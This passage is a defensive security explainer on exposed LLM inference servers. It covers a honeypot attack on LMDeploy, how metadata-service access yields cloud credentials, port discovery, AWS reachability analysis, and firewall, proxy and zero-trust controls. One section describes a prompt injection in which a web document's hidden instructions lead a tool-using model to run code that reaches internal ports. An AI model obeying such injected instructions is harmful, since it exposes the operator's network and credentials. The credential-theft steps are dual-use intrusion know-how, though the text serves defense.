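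The request to disconnect machines didn't use the image loader. In the affected versions, LMDeploy accepted such requests without authentication by default. An attacker who knew or guessed a machine's identifier could have cut the connection between the machine that processes prompts and the one that generates answers. The attacker in this case sent an empty request, which looks more like a test than a serious attempt.

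Sysdig concludes from the last three requests that the attacker was using a script, but those requests came 17 to 19 seconds apart, so a person could also have sent them. All ten requests came from one address in Hong Kong, which may have been a proxy. The target was a decoy, so the attack isn't evidence that a real company lost data. It does show that attackers look for databases and credentials behind an inference server, even one much less popular than vLLM or Ollama.

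### From one machine to a cloud account

The attacker's first request, to the metadata service at 169.254.169.254, was for the most valuable target. The service can give out a machine's cloud credentials, which extend an intrusion as follows:

1. The operator gives A a role, a set of permissions in the company's cloud account. A might need one to download models from the company's storage.
2. Programs on A get temporary credentials for this role from the metadata service, so the operator doesn't have to store a password on the machine.
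3. An attacker who can make A contact the service, and can read the response, gets the same credentials.
4. The attacker uses them from another computer to send commands to the cloud provider. These commands don't pass through A, so A's security group can't block them.

The damage depends on what A's role permits. If the role only lets A read one folder of models, the attacker can steal those models. According to Sysdig, machines with GPUs typically have broad roles that cover models and training data, and these roles often let the machines take on roles in other accounts. If the role includes permission to change security groups, the attacker could open A's internal ports to the internet. The credentials expire, but the attacker can fetch new ones as long as the flaw remains.

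AWS has a newer version of the service, IMDSv2, which an operator can make mandatory. A program must then send an HTTP PUT request to obtain a session token before it can request credentials. LMDeploy's image loader could send only GET requests, so it couldn't have obtained a token. Sysdig considers mandatory IMDSv2 the most worthwhile single protection against this kind of flaw, and also recommends restricting which addresses an inference server can contact. But an intruder who can run code on A, for example through an internal port, can send a PUT request like any other program.

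### Code written by the model

A model with access to tools can also become a route into the network. vLLM's demonstration tool for running model-written code is off by default, but its container may be able to reach the metadata service and the local network.

Suppose an employee asks the model to summarise a document from the internet, and the document contains hidden instructions to run certain code (a prompt injection). If the model follows the instructions, the code might connect to an internal port on B, which accepts connections from A because the two machines serve the model together. The firewall can't distinguish this connection from normal traffic between A and B.

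Such code can do more than LMDeploy's image loader, which can only fetch web addresses. For example, the code can send the PUT request that IMDSv2 requires. Operators can limit the metadata service's replies to one network hop, which keeps them from reaching a container on Docker's default bridge. This limit doesn't protect a container that uses the host's network directly, because the replies reach it without an extra hop. vLLM's developers describe the tool as a reference implementation and suggest that operators build a more isolated one for production.

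## How can an operator find out what is reachable?

An operator can list the ports that programs have opened on the machine, try to connect from other machines, or work out which connections the network's configuration allows. Each method misses something, and the operator can find some open ports only by combining all three.

### Listing sockets on the machine

On Linux, the ss command lists listening sockets, the address and port combinations where programs accept connections. Its manual page, *ss(8)*, describes options for showing only listening sockets, identifying the program using each one, and choosing between IPv4 and IPv6.

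A thread on vLLM's forum, *Vllm sockets usecase (criu, k8s, checkpointing)*, contains such a list for a single machine running a small model:

| Listening address | Ports | Which machines the address admits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0.0.0 | 8000, the API port | Any machine, over IPv4 |
| 127.0.0.2, another loopback address | 13 random ports | Only the same machine |
| * (every interface) | 55381, also random | Any machine, normally over both IPv4 and IPv6 |

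A reply in the thread, apparently from an automated assistant, states that the internal sockets "are not exposed for external access", but the list shows that port 55381 is. Another post traces that port to torch.distributed, whose TCPStore is known to expose its port. The post also suggests two settings for choosing a different interface, but they belong to the communication libraries Gloo and NCCL and may not affect TCPStore. An operator who uses them should therefore list the sockets again. Reading the configuration is no substitute for listing the sockets, as vLLM's cache-transfer flaw showed.

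The list doesn't show filters, so it looks the same whether a security group blocks port 55381 or allows all traffic to it. It also covers only one network namespace, the set of interfaces and addresses available to a group of programs. Containers usually have their own namespaces, so the operator has to run ss separately for each. The forum user also kept only the lines containing "vllm", which would hide other programs, such as a monitoring exporter on port 9400.

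### Probing from several places

Nmap, a free port scanner, can test whether a connection gets through. It sends a SYN, the message that starts a TCP connection, and classifies the port by the response, as Nmap's *Port Scanning Techniques* explains:

| Response | Nmap's term | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SYN/ACK | Open | A program accepts connections |
| RST | Closed | The probe arrived, but no program is listening |
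| Nothing after several attempts, or certain error messages | Filtered | Nmap can't tell whether a program is listening |

The result depends on where the probe starts. In an example from Nmap's *Port Scanning Basics*, port 135 is open to a scanner on the same network and filtered for one across the internet at the same moment. For machine A, the operator therefore needs to probe from at least four places:

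- the internet, to test the security group and any firewall at the edge;
- a neighbouring machine, whose traffic doesn't pass the edge firewall;
- a staff machine, to test the filters between the office and the servers;
- another container on A, because model-written code in a container may be able to reach internal ports.

Probing A from A itself says little about other machines, because Linux handles such connections internally and they never cross the network's filters.

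The operator has to repeat each probe over IPv6 if the machines use it. A default Nmap scan tries only 1,000 TCP ports, about 1.5% of the total, so it could easily miss a random port such as 55381.

AWS's *Network Scanning in Security Hub* describes an optional feature that probes a customer's machines over the internet from outside the customer's accounts. Classmethod's *I Tried Detecting Ports Actually Reachable from the Internet* (2026) reports a test on one web server shortly after the feature came out on 9 July. The scan found open port 443 within minutes but misidentified the web server as SMB, a file-sharing service. The probes come from AWS's own addresses, so they can't detect a port that is open only to a company's office or only to neighbouring machines.

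### Why a timeout proves little

If a probe gets no response, a filter in front of A may have dropped it. But the network may also have been congested, the sender may have lacked a route, or a firewall on the sender's side may have blocked the outgoing traffic. An AWS network ACL can admit the probe and drop the reply, because it doesn't track connections. And a filter that drops traffic from one machine may admit it from another.

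Comparing two ports makes the result more useful. If a machine gets a response from port 8000 on A but not from port 55381, then A is on and the route works, so a filter is probably blocking port 55381. This result still applies only to that machine.

A "closed" port can be more worrying than a "filtered" one because it usually means that no filter stopped the probe, so any program that later opens the port will be reachable. Nmap's developers advise scanning closed ports again later. This matters especially for vLLM, because a random port that is closed today could be in use after the next restart.

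### Calculating reachability from the configuration

Testing all 65,536 TCP ports on each of 254 machines from each of the other 253 would take about 4.2 billion probes. AWS developed Tiros, a program that sends no traffic and instead reasons about the network's configuration. Backes, Bayless and colleagues, in *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, describe its three inputs:

1. The specification is a set of logical rules for how AWS's components behave, for example how a route table directs traffic.
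2. The snapshot describes one customer's network, including its machines, subnets, routes and filters.
3. The query is a question such as "Can the internet reach A over TCP on port 55381?"

Tiros combines these into one formula and passes it to a solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true.

The formula represents the network as a graph whose nodes are components such as machines, network interfaces, subnets and gateways. An edge is a possible step from one component to the next, and it can be on or off. The formula also contains a packet header whose values are unknown: 8 bits for the protocol, 32 each for the source and destination addresses, and 16 each for the two ports. These 104 bits allow for about 2 × 10^31 headers, far too many to try one by one.

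Constraints connect the header to the edges. One of them ensures that only traffic addressed to A enters A's network interface. In the notation that Backes and colleagues use, it looks like this:

(dstAdr ≠ 10.0.0.11) ⇒ ¬edge(subnet, A's interface)

This means that if the destination address is not 10.0.0.11, the edge from the subnet to A's interface is off. Other parts of the configuration translate in a similar way. In simplified form:

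- **Routes.** The edge from a subnet's route table to the internet gateway is on only if the most specific route for the destination leads there.
- **Security groups.** The edge into A is on only if at least one rule in A's groups matches the protocol, port and source.
- **Access lists.** The edge into or out of a subnet is on only if the first matching rule allows the traffic.

A check such as "is this address in 10.0.0.0/24?" becomes a comparison of bits.

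Address translation complicates this because it changes the packet header along the way. Bayless, Backes and colleagues explain in *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths* that Tiros makes several copies of the graph, each with its own header. When traffic passes through a NAT gateway, the path continues in the next copy, where the source address is the gateway's rather than the original machine's.

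### How the solver finds a path or rules one out

Tiros adds a start node connected to the source and an end node connected to the destination, and requires a path between them. The solver, MonoSAT, searches for a packet header and a set of edges that satisfy all the constraints. If it finds them, the edges form a permitted path and the header describes a packet that could take it.

To show that no path exists, MonoSAT relies on the fact that turning on another edge can never remove a path. *SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2014) describes the method. The solver decides some of the values and then looks at two versions of the graph:

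1. One contains only edges that are definitely on. If it has a path, the destination is reachable whatever happens to the undecided edges.
2. The other also contains every undecided edge. If even this version has no path, the destination is unreachable with the values chosen so far.
3. In that case, the solver identifies a "cut", a set of switched-off edges that separates the source from the destination. Any path would need at least one of them.
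4. The solver uses this to rule out other combinations of values without trying each one. If it has ruled out all of them, no path exists.

Suppose A has one rule that admits the application server to port 8000 and another that admits members of A's own security group to every port. For the query about whether the internet can reach A on port 55381, the first rule doesn't match because the port is wrong, and the second doesn't match because the source isn't a member of the group. The edge into A is therefore off, and since every path to A needs this edge, no path exists. If the source is a member of the group, the second rule matches and the solver finds a path.

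A bug could make the solver miss a path. *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2024) reduces this risk with proofs that a separate program can check. The method produced and verified proofs for a set of hard Tiros queries from AWS's production use, but outsiders can't repeat the test because the data are private.

The calculation is usually fast. On 10,000 customer networks from December 2018, MonoSAT took a median of 1.39 seconds and a maximum of 2.6 seconds. But it took almost an hour on one artificial network of 10,000 machines with a vast number of separate paths. Soufflé, another solver that Tiros can use, took 81 seconds on the same network.

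The Soufflé version of Tiros can also detect indirect access. Under its rules, one machine can reach another through SSH if it can log in directly, or if it can reach a third machine that can log in to the second. An operator could use such a rule to find staff machines that would let an intruder reach A in two steps, including machines that a list of A's direct connections would not include.

### How close a closed port is to opening

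AWS sells this analysis as Reachability Analyzer. When there is no path, it looks for a "blocked path", a complete route to the destination together with the settings that would have to change to open it. Bayless and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random customer queries without a path. The program found a complete blocked path for 63% of them, and in 60% of those cases only one setting had to change.

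This is also useful to defenders, because if only one setting blocks internet access to port 55381, one mistaken edit will expose it. The 60% probably overstates how often only one setting blocks a port that operators want closed, because many customers use the program to find out why a connection they want doesn't work.

If there are several paths, the program shows only the shortest, so an operator who closes that one should run it again. Operators can also exclude a component from the search. AWS's *Amazon VPC Reachability Analyzer now supports resource exclusion* (2025) gives the example of excluding a firewall to find out whether traffic can get around it.

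### What the model leaves out

Bayless and colleagues describe Tiros as complete for the parts of AWS's networking that it supports, meaning that it finds a path if there is one. It doesn't account for anything outside its model, so it can miss paths that exist or report paths that don't.

AWS's analysis ignores filters on the machine itself, according to AWS's *A simpler way to assess the network exposure of EC2 instances*, so it may report a path to a port that the machine's firewall blocks. But if an operator runs vLLM in Docker, a ufw rule isn't a reason to dismiss such a report, because Docker may bypass the rule.

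Missed paths are more dangerous than false alarms. AWS's Reachability Analyzer considers only IPv4 addresses, so it can't rule out access over IPv6 (AWS, *Reachability Analyzer*). It also misses access through a tunnel program such as ngrok, which opens an outbound connection and receives strangers' requests through it. A related AWS program, Network Access Analyzer, can't follow paths through customers' own machines if those machines change how traffic is forwarded, according to AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026).

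Tunnels between whole networks are easier to include in the analysis if the operator has the configuration of both ends. Batfish is an open-source analysis program, and its *Analyzing public cloud and hybrid networks* shows how it combines a company's AWS configuration with that of the company's own routers.

Some products also check less than an operator might assume. According to AWS's *Amazon Inspector finding types*, Amazon Inspector checks whether ports are reachable from the edges of a cloud network, such as an internet gateway or a VPN. It won't report a port that is open only to other machines inside the network.

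### Finding port 55381

Suppose A runs vLLM by itself, directly on the machine, in the AWS network of 40 machines. A has a public address and the two security group rules from the earlier example. The group that admits its own members is AWS's default group. It contains 25 machines, including A but not the application server. vLLM has opened port 55381 on every interface.

| Check | Result | What the operator still doesn't know |
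|---|---|---|
| Probe all ports from the internet | No response | Whether machines inside can connect |
| Probe all ports from the application server | Port 8000 open, the rest filtered | Whether other machines get the same result |
| List the sockets on A | Ports 8000 and 55381 on every interface | Whether a filter protects port 55381 |
| Analyse the configuration | 24 other machines may connect to every port | Which ports are in use, and whether A has a firewall of its own |
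| Probe port 55381 from one of the 24 machines | Open | What the program behind the port allows |

Port 55381 looks closed from the internet and from the application server. An operator can get the port number from the socket list, learn from the configuration where to probe from, and confirm with the last probe that nothing on A blocks the connection. Scanning every port from one of the 24 machines would also have found the open port, but without the configuration the operator would have had no reason to choose one of those machines over the application server.

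An optional agent in the older version of Amazon Inspector combined two of these steps by reporting which programs were listening on reachable ports, but AWS's *Amazon Inspector Classic findings* gives 20 May 2026 as the end of support.

### When to repeat the check

The result for port 55381 may be out of date once vLLM restarts, because it can choose a different random port. An update may add sockets or change their addresses, and a colleague may attach another security group to A. The operator should list the sockets after every restart or update, and rerun the configuration analysis whenever rules or routes change.

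Much of this can run automatically. In 2018, AWS described how a change to a security group could trigger a new analysis. A fixed schedule leaves gaps, because the current version of Inspector checks only every 12 hours and strangers can find an open port sooner. Analysing a change before making it is safer. Backes and colleagues report that the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates does this with new network designs, to rule out paths an attacker could use to take data out.

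After changing the machine's own firewall, an operator needs to probe again, because neither the socket list nor AWS's analysis would show the effect. For example, Docker's firewalld reload flaw could expose a port published to 127.0.0.1, but A's socket list would still have shown that port on loopback. An ordinary probe of 10.0.0.11 from a neighbouring machine would also have missed the exposure. To find it, a tester would have had to add a route through A and probe the container's own address.

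## Which access controls reduce the exposure, and where does each fail?

An access control can limit how many machines can connect to an inference server or what they can do once connected. Few controls do both, so most operators need several. In the running example, the most important steps are to let only A and B reach the internal ports and to authenticate callers on the API port.

Unless stated otherwise, the configurations below are for machine A on the shared segment of 254 machines. A and B serve the model together, and the only application that uses it runs on a server at 10.0.0.20.

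### Controls that reduce the reachable set

The operator can bind vLLM to loopback (`--host 127.0.0.1`), so that no other machine can connect to its port 8000 directly, and let the application connect through an SSH tunnel. On the application server, `ssh -N -L 8000:127.0.0.1:8000 tunnel@10.0.0.11` opens port 8000 on that server's loopback address. SSH encrypts what the application sends to that port and forwards it to port 8000 on A.

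The tunnel's weak point is its SSH key. An ordinary key also lets its holder log in to A, so an intruder who takes over the application server could do more than they could through port 8000. In A's list of accepted keys, the operator can limit this key to one destination (`permitopen="127.0.0.1:8000"`) and stop it from running commands (`command="/bin/false"`).

A host firewall, which runs on A itself, can protect the other ports too. With ufw, the operator needs three main rules:

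- `ufw default deny incoming` blocks everything that no other rule allows.
- `ufw allow from 10.0.0.20 to any port 8000 proto tcp` admits the application server to the API port.
- `ufw allow from 10.0.0.12` admits B to every port, because vLLM may choose random ones.

The operator should add a rule allowing their own remote login before turning the firewall on, and set up B in the same way. Only A, B and the application server can then reach port 8000, and only A and B can reach the internal ports. vLLM's developers call a carefully configured firewall the best way to protect the system.

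ufw doesn't filter ports that Docker publishes, so an operator who uses Docker should publish them only to loopback. For Ollama, Cornelißen recommends the option `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434`. Another problem is that the rules trust IP addresses, which a neighbour can fake. When A asks the segment for the hardware address of 10.0.0.20, an intruder's machine can answer with its own. A then sends the application server's traffic to the intruder, who can pose as that server.

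In the cloud, the narrow security group from the earlier example has much the same effect as a host firewall. It allows traffic to port 8000 only from the application's group, and to the internal ports only from the GPU machines' own group. The provider enforces these rules outside the machine, so an intruder with administrator rights on A can't turn them off from there. On AWS, attaching another group with wider rules would undo the restriction, so the operator should limit who can attach groups to A.

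A separate segment for the internal ports requires a second network interface on each GPU machine. Suppose machines A and B have the addresses 192.168.50.1 and 192.168.50.2 on this segment, and no other machine is connected to it. The operator sets `VLLM_HOST_IP`, `--kv-ip` and the data-parallel master address to 192.168.50.1 on A, and sets `VLLM_HOST_IP` to 192.168.50.2 on B.

These settings are not enough, because PyTorch's TCPStore may still listen on the shared segment. The operator also has to replace the firewall rule for B with one that names the private interface, such as `ufw allow in on eth1`. This also stops a neighbour from reaching the internal ports with a faked address, because the neighbour's traffic arrives through the other interface.

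On Kubernetes, a network policy for the vLLM pods can let them connect to each other on all ports and admit the chat application's pod to port 8000. If that pod has the label "chat" and is in a namespace (a named division of the cluster) called "apps", the operator has to put the label and the namespace in the same entry of the policy's list of sources. An extra hyphen would split them into two entries, and Kubernetes would then admit pods that match either one. With 200 pods in the apps namespace, all 200 could reach port 8000 instead of one. The application would still work normally, so nobody would have a reason to look for the error.

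A VPN is useful if employees use the model directly. Suppose ten of the 2,000 staff machines on the corporate network need access. The operator can install WireGuard, a free VPN program, on A and give each of the ten machines its own key. The rule `ufw allow in on wg0 to any port 8000 proto tcp` then admits only traffic from the VPN interface, wg0. By the earlier estimate, this cuts the yearly chance that an intruder controls at least one admitted staff machine from almost 100% to about 5%.

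Malware on one of the ten laptops can use the VPN as easily as the employee can. A company-wide VPN also doesn't help if it gives every employee access to the whole network, because it then lets home computers reach A without blocking any computer that already could.

### Controls that limit what a connection can do

A reverse proxy can block outside requests to the API paths that vLLM serves without requiring a key. The operator runs vLLM on 127.0.0.1:8000 and nginx, a common web server, on port 443 of the server's network address. Nginx forwards requests for `/v1/chat/completions` and returns an error for all others. A caller can then use the model but can't pause it, change its weights or run it through `/invocations`. vLLM's developers also recommend the proxy for authentication, logging and limiting the number of requests.

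The operator has to list exact paths (`location = /v1/chat/completions` in nginx), because the shorter `location /v1/` admits every path that begins with /v1/. That may include /v1/load_lora_adapter, which lets a caller change the model's behaviour by loading a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights. vLLM leaves this path off by default, and its developers advise giving only trusted administrators access to it.

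Even an exact list of allowed paths doesn't determine which code handles a request. A vLLM plugin can register a path that already exists and silently replace the original function. The proxy would still forward requests for /v1/chat/completions, but the plugin's function would handle them.

An operator who copies an example configuration may also end up with a proxy that admits everyone. As Cornelißen points out, the nginx example in Ollama's documentation only forwards requests, so the operator has to add a login. The same applies to the documentation's examples for ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel.

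With mutual certificates, the proxy and the caller each prove their identity when they set up an encrypted connection. The operator creates a certificate authority, which is a key for signing certificates, and uses it to issue one certificate to the application server. In nginx, `ssl_verify_client on` then rejects callers without a certificate from that authority. A neighbour who fakes the address 10.0.0.20 can't get in because they don't have the certificate's private key.

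Client certificate checks fail if the operator uses the company's general certificate authority and it has already issued certificates to all 2,000 staff machines. nginx would accept all of those certificates unless the operator also checked the name in each one.

Outbound filtering limits what an attacker can make A contact. On AWS, the operator can delete the default rule that allows all outgoing traffic and permit only connections to B and to the company's model storage. vLLM's `--allowed-media-domains` option limits which websites it fetches images from. For the metadata service, the operator can require IMDSv2, limit replies to one network hop, and give A a role that can only read its own models.

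AWS security groups don't filter traffic to the metadata service, so programs on A could still reach it if every outbound rule were deleted. A rule in A's own firewall can stop the account that runs vLLM from reaching it. For Ollama, Cornelißen recommends allowing connections only to the registries the operator needs, so that strangers can't make the server download a model from an address of their own. They could still make it download any model in a permitted public registry, including one they had published there.

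Patching removes known flaws but doesn't change who can connect. Fixing the flaw that let callers bypass vLLM's API key requires version 0.22.0 or later, and fixing Bleeding Llama requires Ollama 0.17.1 or later. Updates can come too late, since someone attacked an LMDeploy decoy within four days of the first advisory. Developers won't issue updates for behaviour they consider normal, such as PyTorch's open ports.

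### Which controls still help after a compromise?

The three middle columns show where the operator can use each control. The last column covers the case where an intruder has taken over a neighbouring machine or a staff machine.

| Control | Cloud network | Shared segment | Corporate network | After a compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback with an SSH tunnel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Helps, unless the machine has an SSH key for A |
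| Host firewall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Helps, unless it admits the machine or the intruder fakes an admitted address |
| Narrow security group | Yes | No | No | Helps, unless it admits the machine |
| Separate segment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Protects only the internal ports |
| Kubernetes network policy | If A is in a cluster | If A is in a cluster | If A is in a cluster | Helps, unless it admits the machine or pod |
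| VPN | Yes | Yes, if a firewall blocks other connections | Yes, if a firewall blocks other connections | Helps, unless the machine has a VPN key |
| Reverse proxy with listed paths | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limits the intruder to those paths |
| Mutual certificates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Helps, unless the machine has a valid certificate |
| Outbound and metadata limits | Yes | Outbound only | Outbound only | Limits what the intruder can reach through A |
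| Patching | Yes | Yes | Yes | Removes known flaws |

If the intruder takes over the application server instead, most of these controls fail together, because that server has an allowed address, the SSH key and the certificate. The proxy's list of paths, the outbound limits and patching would still help, but the intruder could use the model as the application does. Each machine that legitimately uses the model therefore needs about as much protection as A.

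### Isolation or zero trust?

Security specialists disagree about how far to rely on network isolation. The developers of vLLM and PyTorch rely on it, partly because checks between machines would take time. They think machines in the same deployment should be able to trust each other, and the operator should keep everyone else out.

The alternative is called zero trust. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a publication of the US standards agency NIST, states that "network location alone does not imply trust." An organisation should assume that an attacker is already on its network, authenticate every connection and encrypt all traffic. Requests from inside the network have to meet the same requirements as requests from the internet.

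In this design, a request for access proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The caller contacts an enforcement point, such as the proxy in front of vLLM.
2. The enforcement point asks a decision point whether to allow the request.
3. The decision point applies the organisation's rules to what it knows about the user and the machine, for example whether the machine has current updates.
4. The enforcement point opens or refuses the connection. It can also end the connection later if the decision changes.

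Rose and colleagues compare the area behind an enforcement point to an airport's boarding area, where staff trust everyone who has passed the security check. They call this area an implicit trust zone and want it to be as small as possible, because the checkpoint can't control what happens behind it.

Microsegmentation makes these zones smaller. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025) explains that a traditional network might put all of a data centre's servers in one segment, where any compromised machine in the organisation could reach them. With microsegmentation, each server can communicate only with the servers it needs. The rules can also depend on the user's identity and the state of their machine, as well as the address.

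The two views overlap more than they appear to, because a segment that contains only A and B is both an isolated network and an implicit trust zone of two machines. They differ mainly on what should happen inside the zone and on whether being on the company network should affect a client's access to the API port.

The case for relying on network isolation instead of encryption is strongest for the data that GPUs exchange while they generate text, because small encryption delays can add up. As an illustration, suppose a model has 80 layers and tensor parallelism requires two exchanges per layer, or 160 for each token (a word or part of one). If encryption added 10 microseconds to each exchange, every token would take 1.6 milliseconds longer, an 8% delay for a model that normally takes 20 milliseconds per token.

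The performance objection is much weaker for authentication. Two machines can check each other's identity once, when they connect, and then exchange data for hours without repeating the check. On the API port, a check that takes a few milliseconds hardly matters if the answer takes several seconds. Filtering also seems to add little delay. *How segmented is my network?* (Dube, 2026) cites an earlier test in which microsegmentation added minimal delay and no packet loss.

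**Operating effort.** Isolating A and B takes a second interface on each machine and a few firewall rules. Zero trust across a whole organisation is far more work. The US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), written for the military and related organisations, sorts 152 activities into five phases. A team with one inference server can skip most of this and require a certificate at its proxy, but somebody still has to renew certificates and revoke them when a machine is lost.

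*Why network segmentation projects fail* (Dube, 2026) surveyed 400 US practitioners who had worked on failed segmentation projects. Respondents rated twelve possible causes from 1 to 5. Fear of outages had the highest average (4.2), and several technical causes, such as not knowing which machines the network contained, averaged 4.1. About half of the respondents belonged to a group that blamed nearly every cause.

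About two-thirds of the failed projects aimed for large segments rather than microsegments, so traditional isolation can fail too. But Dube surveyed only people whose projects had failed, so the results don't show which approach fails more often. Each project had only one respondent, and all the organisations had at least 500 employees. Dube works for Cisco, which sells segmentation products.

Projects that included campus networks, which connect an organisation's buildings and staff machines, were more common in the two groups with the broadest or most technical problems. This suggests that an operator should isolate the GPU machines first rather than wait for the company to reorganise its whole network.

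A mistaken firewall rule could open every port on A to the shared segment. If the operator relied on isolation alone, 252 more machines could then send messages to an internal port, and one message might be enough to run code. If the proxy also requires a certificate, the mistake doesn't give neighbours access to the model through the proxy. But the certificate doesn't protect port 29500, because PyTorch doesn't require one.

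The operator can add a second barrier for the internal ports, such as a host firewall as well as a security group. If each is misconfigured 5% of the time and the mistakes are independent, both are misconfigured 0.25% of the time. The mistakes won't be fully independent if the same person or template created both sets of rules.

Zero trust can also fail when many servers rely on one decision point, because a wrong rule there could admit an intruder to all of them or lock everyone out. Rose and colleagues list both interference with the decision process and attacks that make it unavailable as threats to a zero trust architecture.

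It makes sense for a deployment like A and B to use isolation for the internal ports, where the software offers no authentication, and zero trust for the API port, where a check adds little overhead. Rose and colleagues also expect most organisations to mix the two approaches.

### Does segmentation limit intrusions?

Network segmentation prevents direct attacks on a server from machines that can't connect to it. An intruder can still look for an indirect route, so how much segmentation reduces the damage from real intrusions is less certain. The available studies of that effect rely on simulations, calculations and opinions.

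Dube's survey paper cites experiments in which simulated attacks stayed entirely within isolated segments. *How segmented is my network?* cites another comparison, in which firewalls between zones reduced successful lateral movement. Such experiments show that the filters work as intended, but they can't measure how often real administrators leave a gap or real intruders find another way in.

Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021) give the clearest numbers, in *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*. They represented a network as two graphs, one of the connections between machines and one of the steps an attacker could take, and calculated how exposed the network was and how well it could resist an attacker with a particular goal. Their measures improved by 60% to 90% after microsegmentation. The measures describe possible routes rather than what attackers did, so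 this result doesn't mean 60% to 90% fewer intrusions. One of the four researchers worked for ditno, a security vendor.

Some figures that vendors promote don't measure whether a control stops intruders. TechIntelPro's *Zero Networks Powers CISA's Zero Trust Microsegmentation* reports that 96% of 145 IT professionals surveyed considered microsegmentation critical, which shows only that the idea is popular. Zero Networks, which publicised the survey, sells microsegmentation and also advertises savings of 86% over older products.

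None of these studies compares real intrusions in segmented and unsegmented networks. The SemiAnalysis tests of rented GPU clusters come closer to real conditions and show what can happen without separation, but they don't measure how many intrusions separation prevents.

### Measuring how segmented a network is

Dube also proposes a measure of segmentation that doesn't depend on any particular attack. It is the share of all pairs of machines that may not communicate directly. If a network has n machines and E pairs may communicate, then:

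S = 1 − E / (n(n − 1) / 2)

S is 0 if every machine can connect to every other, and 1 if none can. Testing every pair would take too long on a large network, so Dube tests a random sample. For a margin of error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, the sample needs 1.96² / (4 × 0.1²) = 96.04 pairs, rounded up to 97, regardless of the size of the network.

This measure is useful for tracking a whole company but too coarse for a single inference server. The segment of 254 machines has 32,131 pairs. If firewalls let A communicate only with B and the application server, and B only with A, they block 503 pairs, and S rises only from 0 to 0.016. A sample of 97 pairs couldn't reliably detect such a small change. But the number of machines that can connect to A would fall from 254 to 3, counting A itself. To check A, the operator should try connecting to it from each of the other 253 machines.

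Finding no open connections in 97 tests doesn't prove none exist. Dube calculates that up to 1.5% of pairs could plausibly be open, assuming a typical network allows about 1%. On this segment, that would be about 480 pairs, which could include a staff machine's connection to port 29500.

Dube's data also suggest that companies could make their rules much stricter. In the five most connected company networks in a Cisco dataset, only 1.7% to 10.2% of pairs communicated during several days of recording. Some connections are rare but necessary, such as those for disaster recovery, so an operator shouldn't block every connection that went unused for a few days.

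CISA suggests starting in a permissive mode, in which the system reports connections that break the new rules but doesn't block them. For A, this could reveal that a monitoring system needs port 9400 or that a weekly backup uses another port. CISA recommends protecting one application or group of machines at a time:

1. Choose what to protect.
2. Find out which other systems it depends on.
3. Choose the rules.
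4. Test the rules, then enforce them.

CISA also advises organisations to learn how an attacker could bypass each kind of segmentation. Rules on network devices use equipment the organisation already has, but these devices may have little information about which user or program opened a connection. Software on each machine can have more of this information, but it needs maintenance and may not run on older equipment.

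### Official guidance for AI systems

NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) applies most directly to inference servers. The agency wrote it with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom for organisations that run AI systems built by somebody else, on their own premises or in a private cloud. Many operators of vLLM and Ollama fit this description.

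The agencies recommend firewalls that admit only listed connections, authentication and encryption for the API, and isolated containers or virtual machines for running models. Operators should also adopt a zero trust mindset, which assumes that a breach is inevitable or has already happened. In a major incident, they should be able to close all incoming connections at once. On AWS, deleting A's inbound rules may not close them all, because tracked connections can stay open.

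Some of the advice, such as requiring two people to approve access to a model's weights, is more than a small team could manage. The guidance also doesn't specifically cover the ports between cluster machines. It does recommend that organisations ask an AI system's main developer for a threat model, a description of the attacks the developer considered. vLLM's security documentation partly serves this purpose by listing the internal ports and the API paths that need no key.

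NIST is still developing more detailed US guidance, with sets of security controls planned for several kinds of AI systems, including language models and agents. According to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST had published only an outline for predictive AI by October 2026. (The title follows a presidential order to use "super intelligence" for all AI.) *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and its German counterpart, recommends limiting the access rights of systems built on language models and having humans supervise critical decisions. These measures matter most if a model can run code or use other tools, because a proxy at the API port doesn't control what the model does after a request passes through.

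### What to do first

For a small team with one or two GPU machines, the greatest danger is probably a single setting that opens the server to strangers. The team should start with steps that take minutes:

1. Keep the API port on loopback and connect through an SSH tunnel. If several people need the model, use a VPN that admits only them.
2. Block all other incoming connections with a host firewall or security group. This is necessary even with one machine, because vLLM may open an internal port on every interface. If the server runs in Docker, publish its ports only to 127.0.0.1.
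3. Install updates promptly, including ones whose release notes don't mention security.
4. Before giving more applications access, add a reverse proxy with a login and a short list of API paths.
5. Limit outgoing connections and the machine's cloud role, and turn off features nobody uses, such as Ollama's cloud models.

A cluster operator has more machines to protect and often serves several teams or customers. An intruder who reaches an internal port may be able to take over a whole deployment, so these ports come first:

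1. Give each deployment its own segment, and enforce the separation on equipment that customers can't control. Add a host firewall on each machine in case the segment's rules are wrong.
2. Make the proxy the only way to reach the model. Require mutual certificates and admit only listed API paths.
3. Make IMDSv2 mandatory, give machines narrow roles, and block outgoing connections they don't need.
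4. Prepare to install urgent updates within hours, and to disconnect a deployment if no update exists yet.
5. Test the ports from a neighbouring machine and from another customer's account after every change to the network.
6. Extend microsegmentation to the rest of the organisation gradually, starting with the machines that can connect to the proxy.
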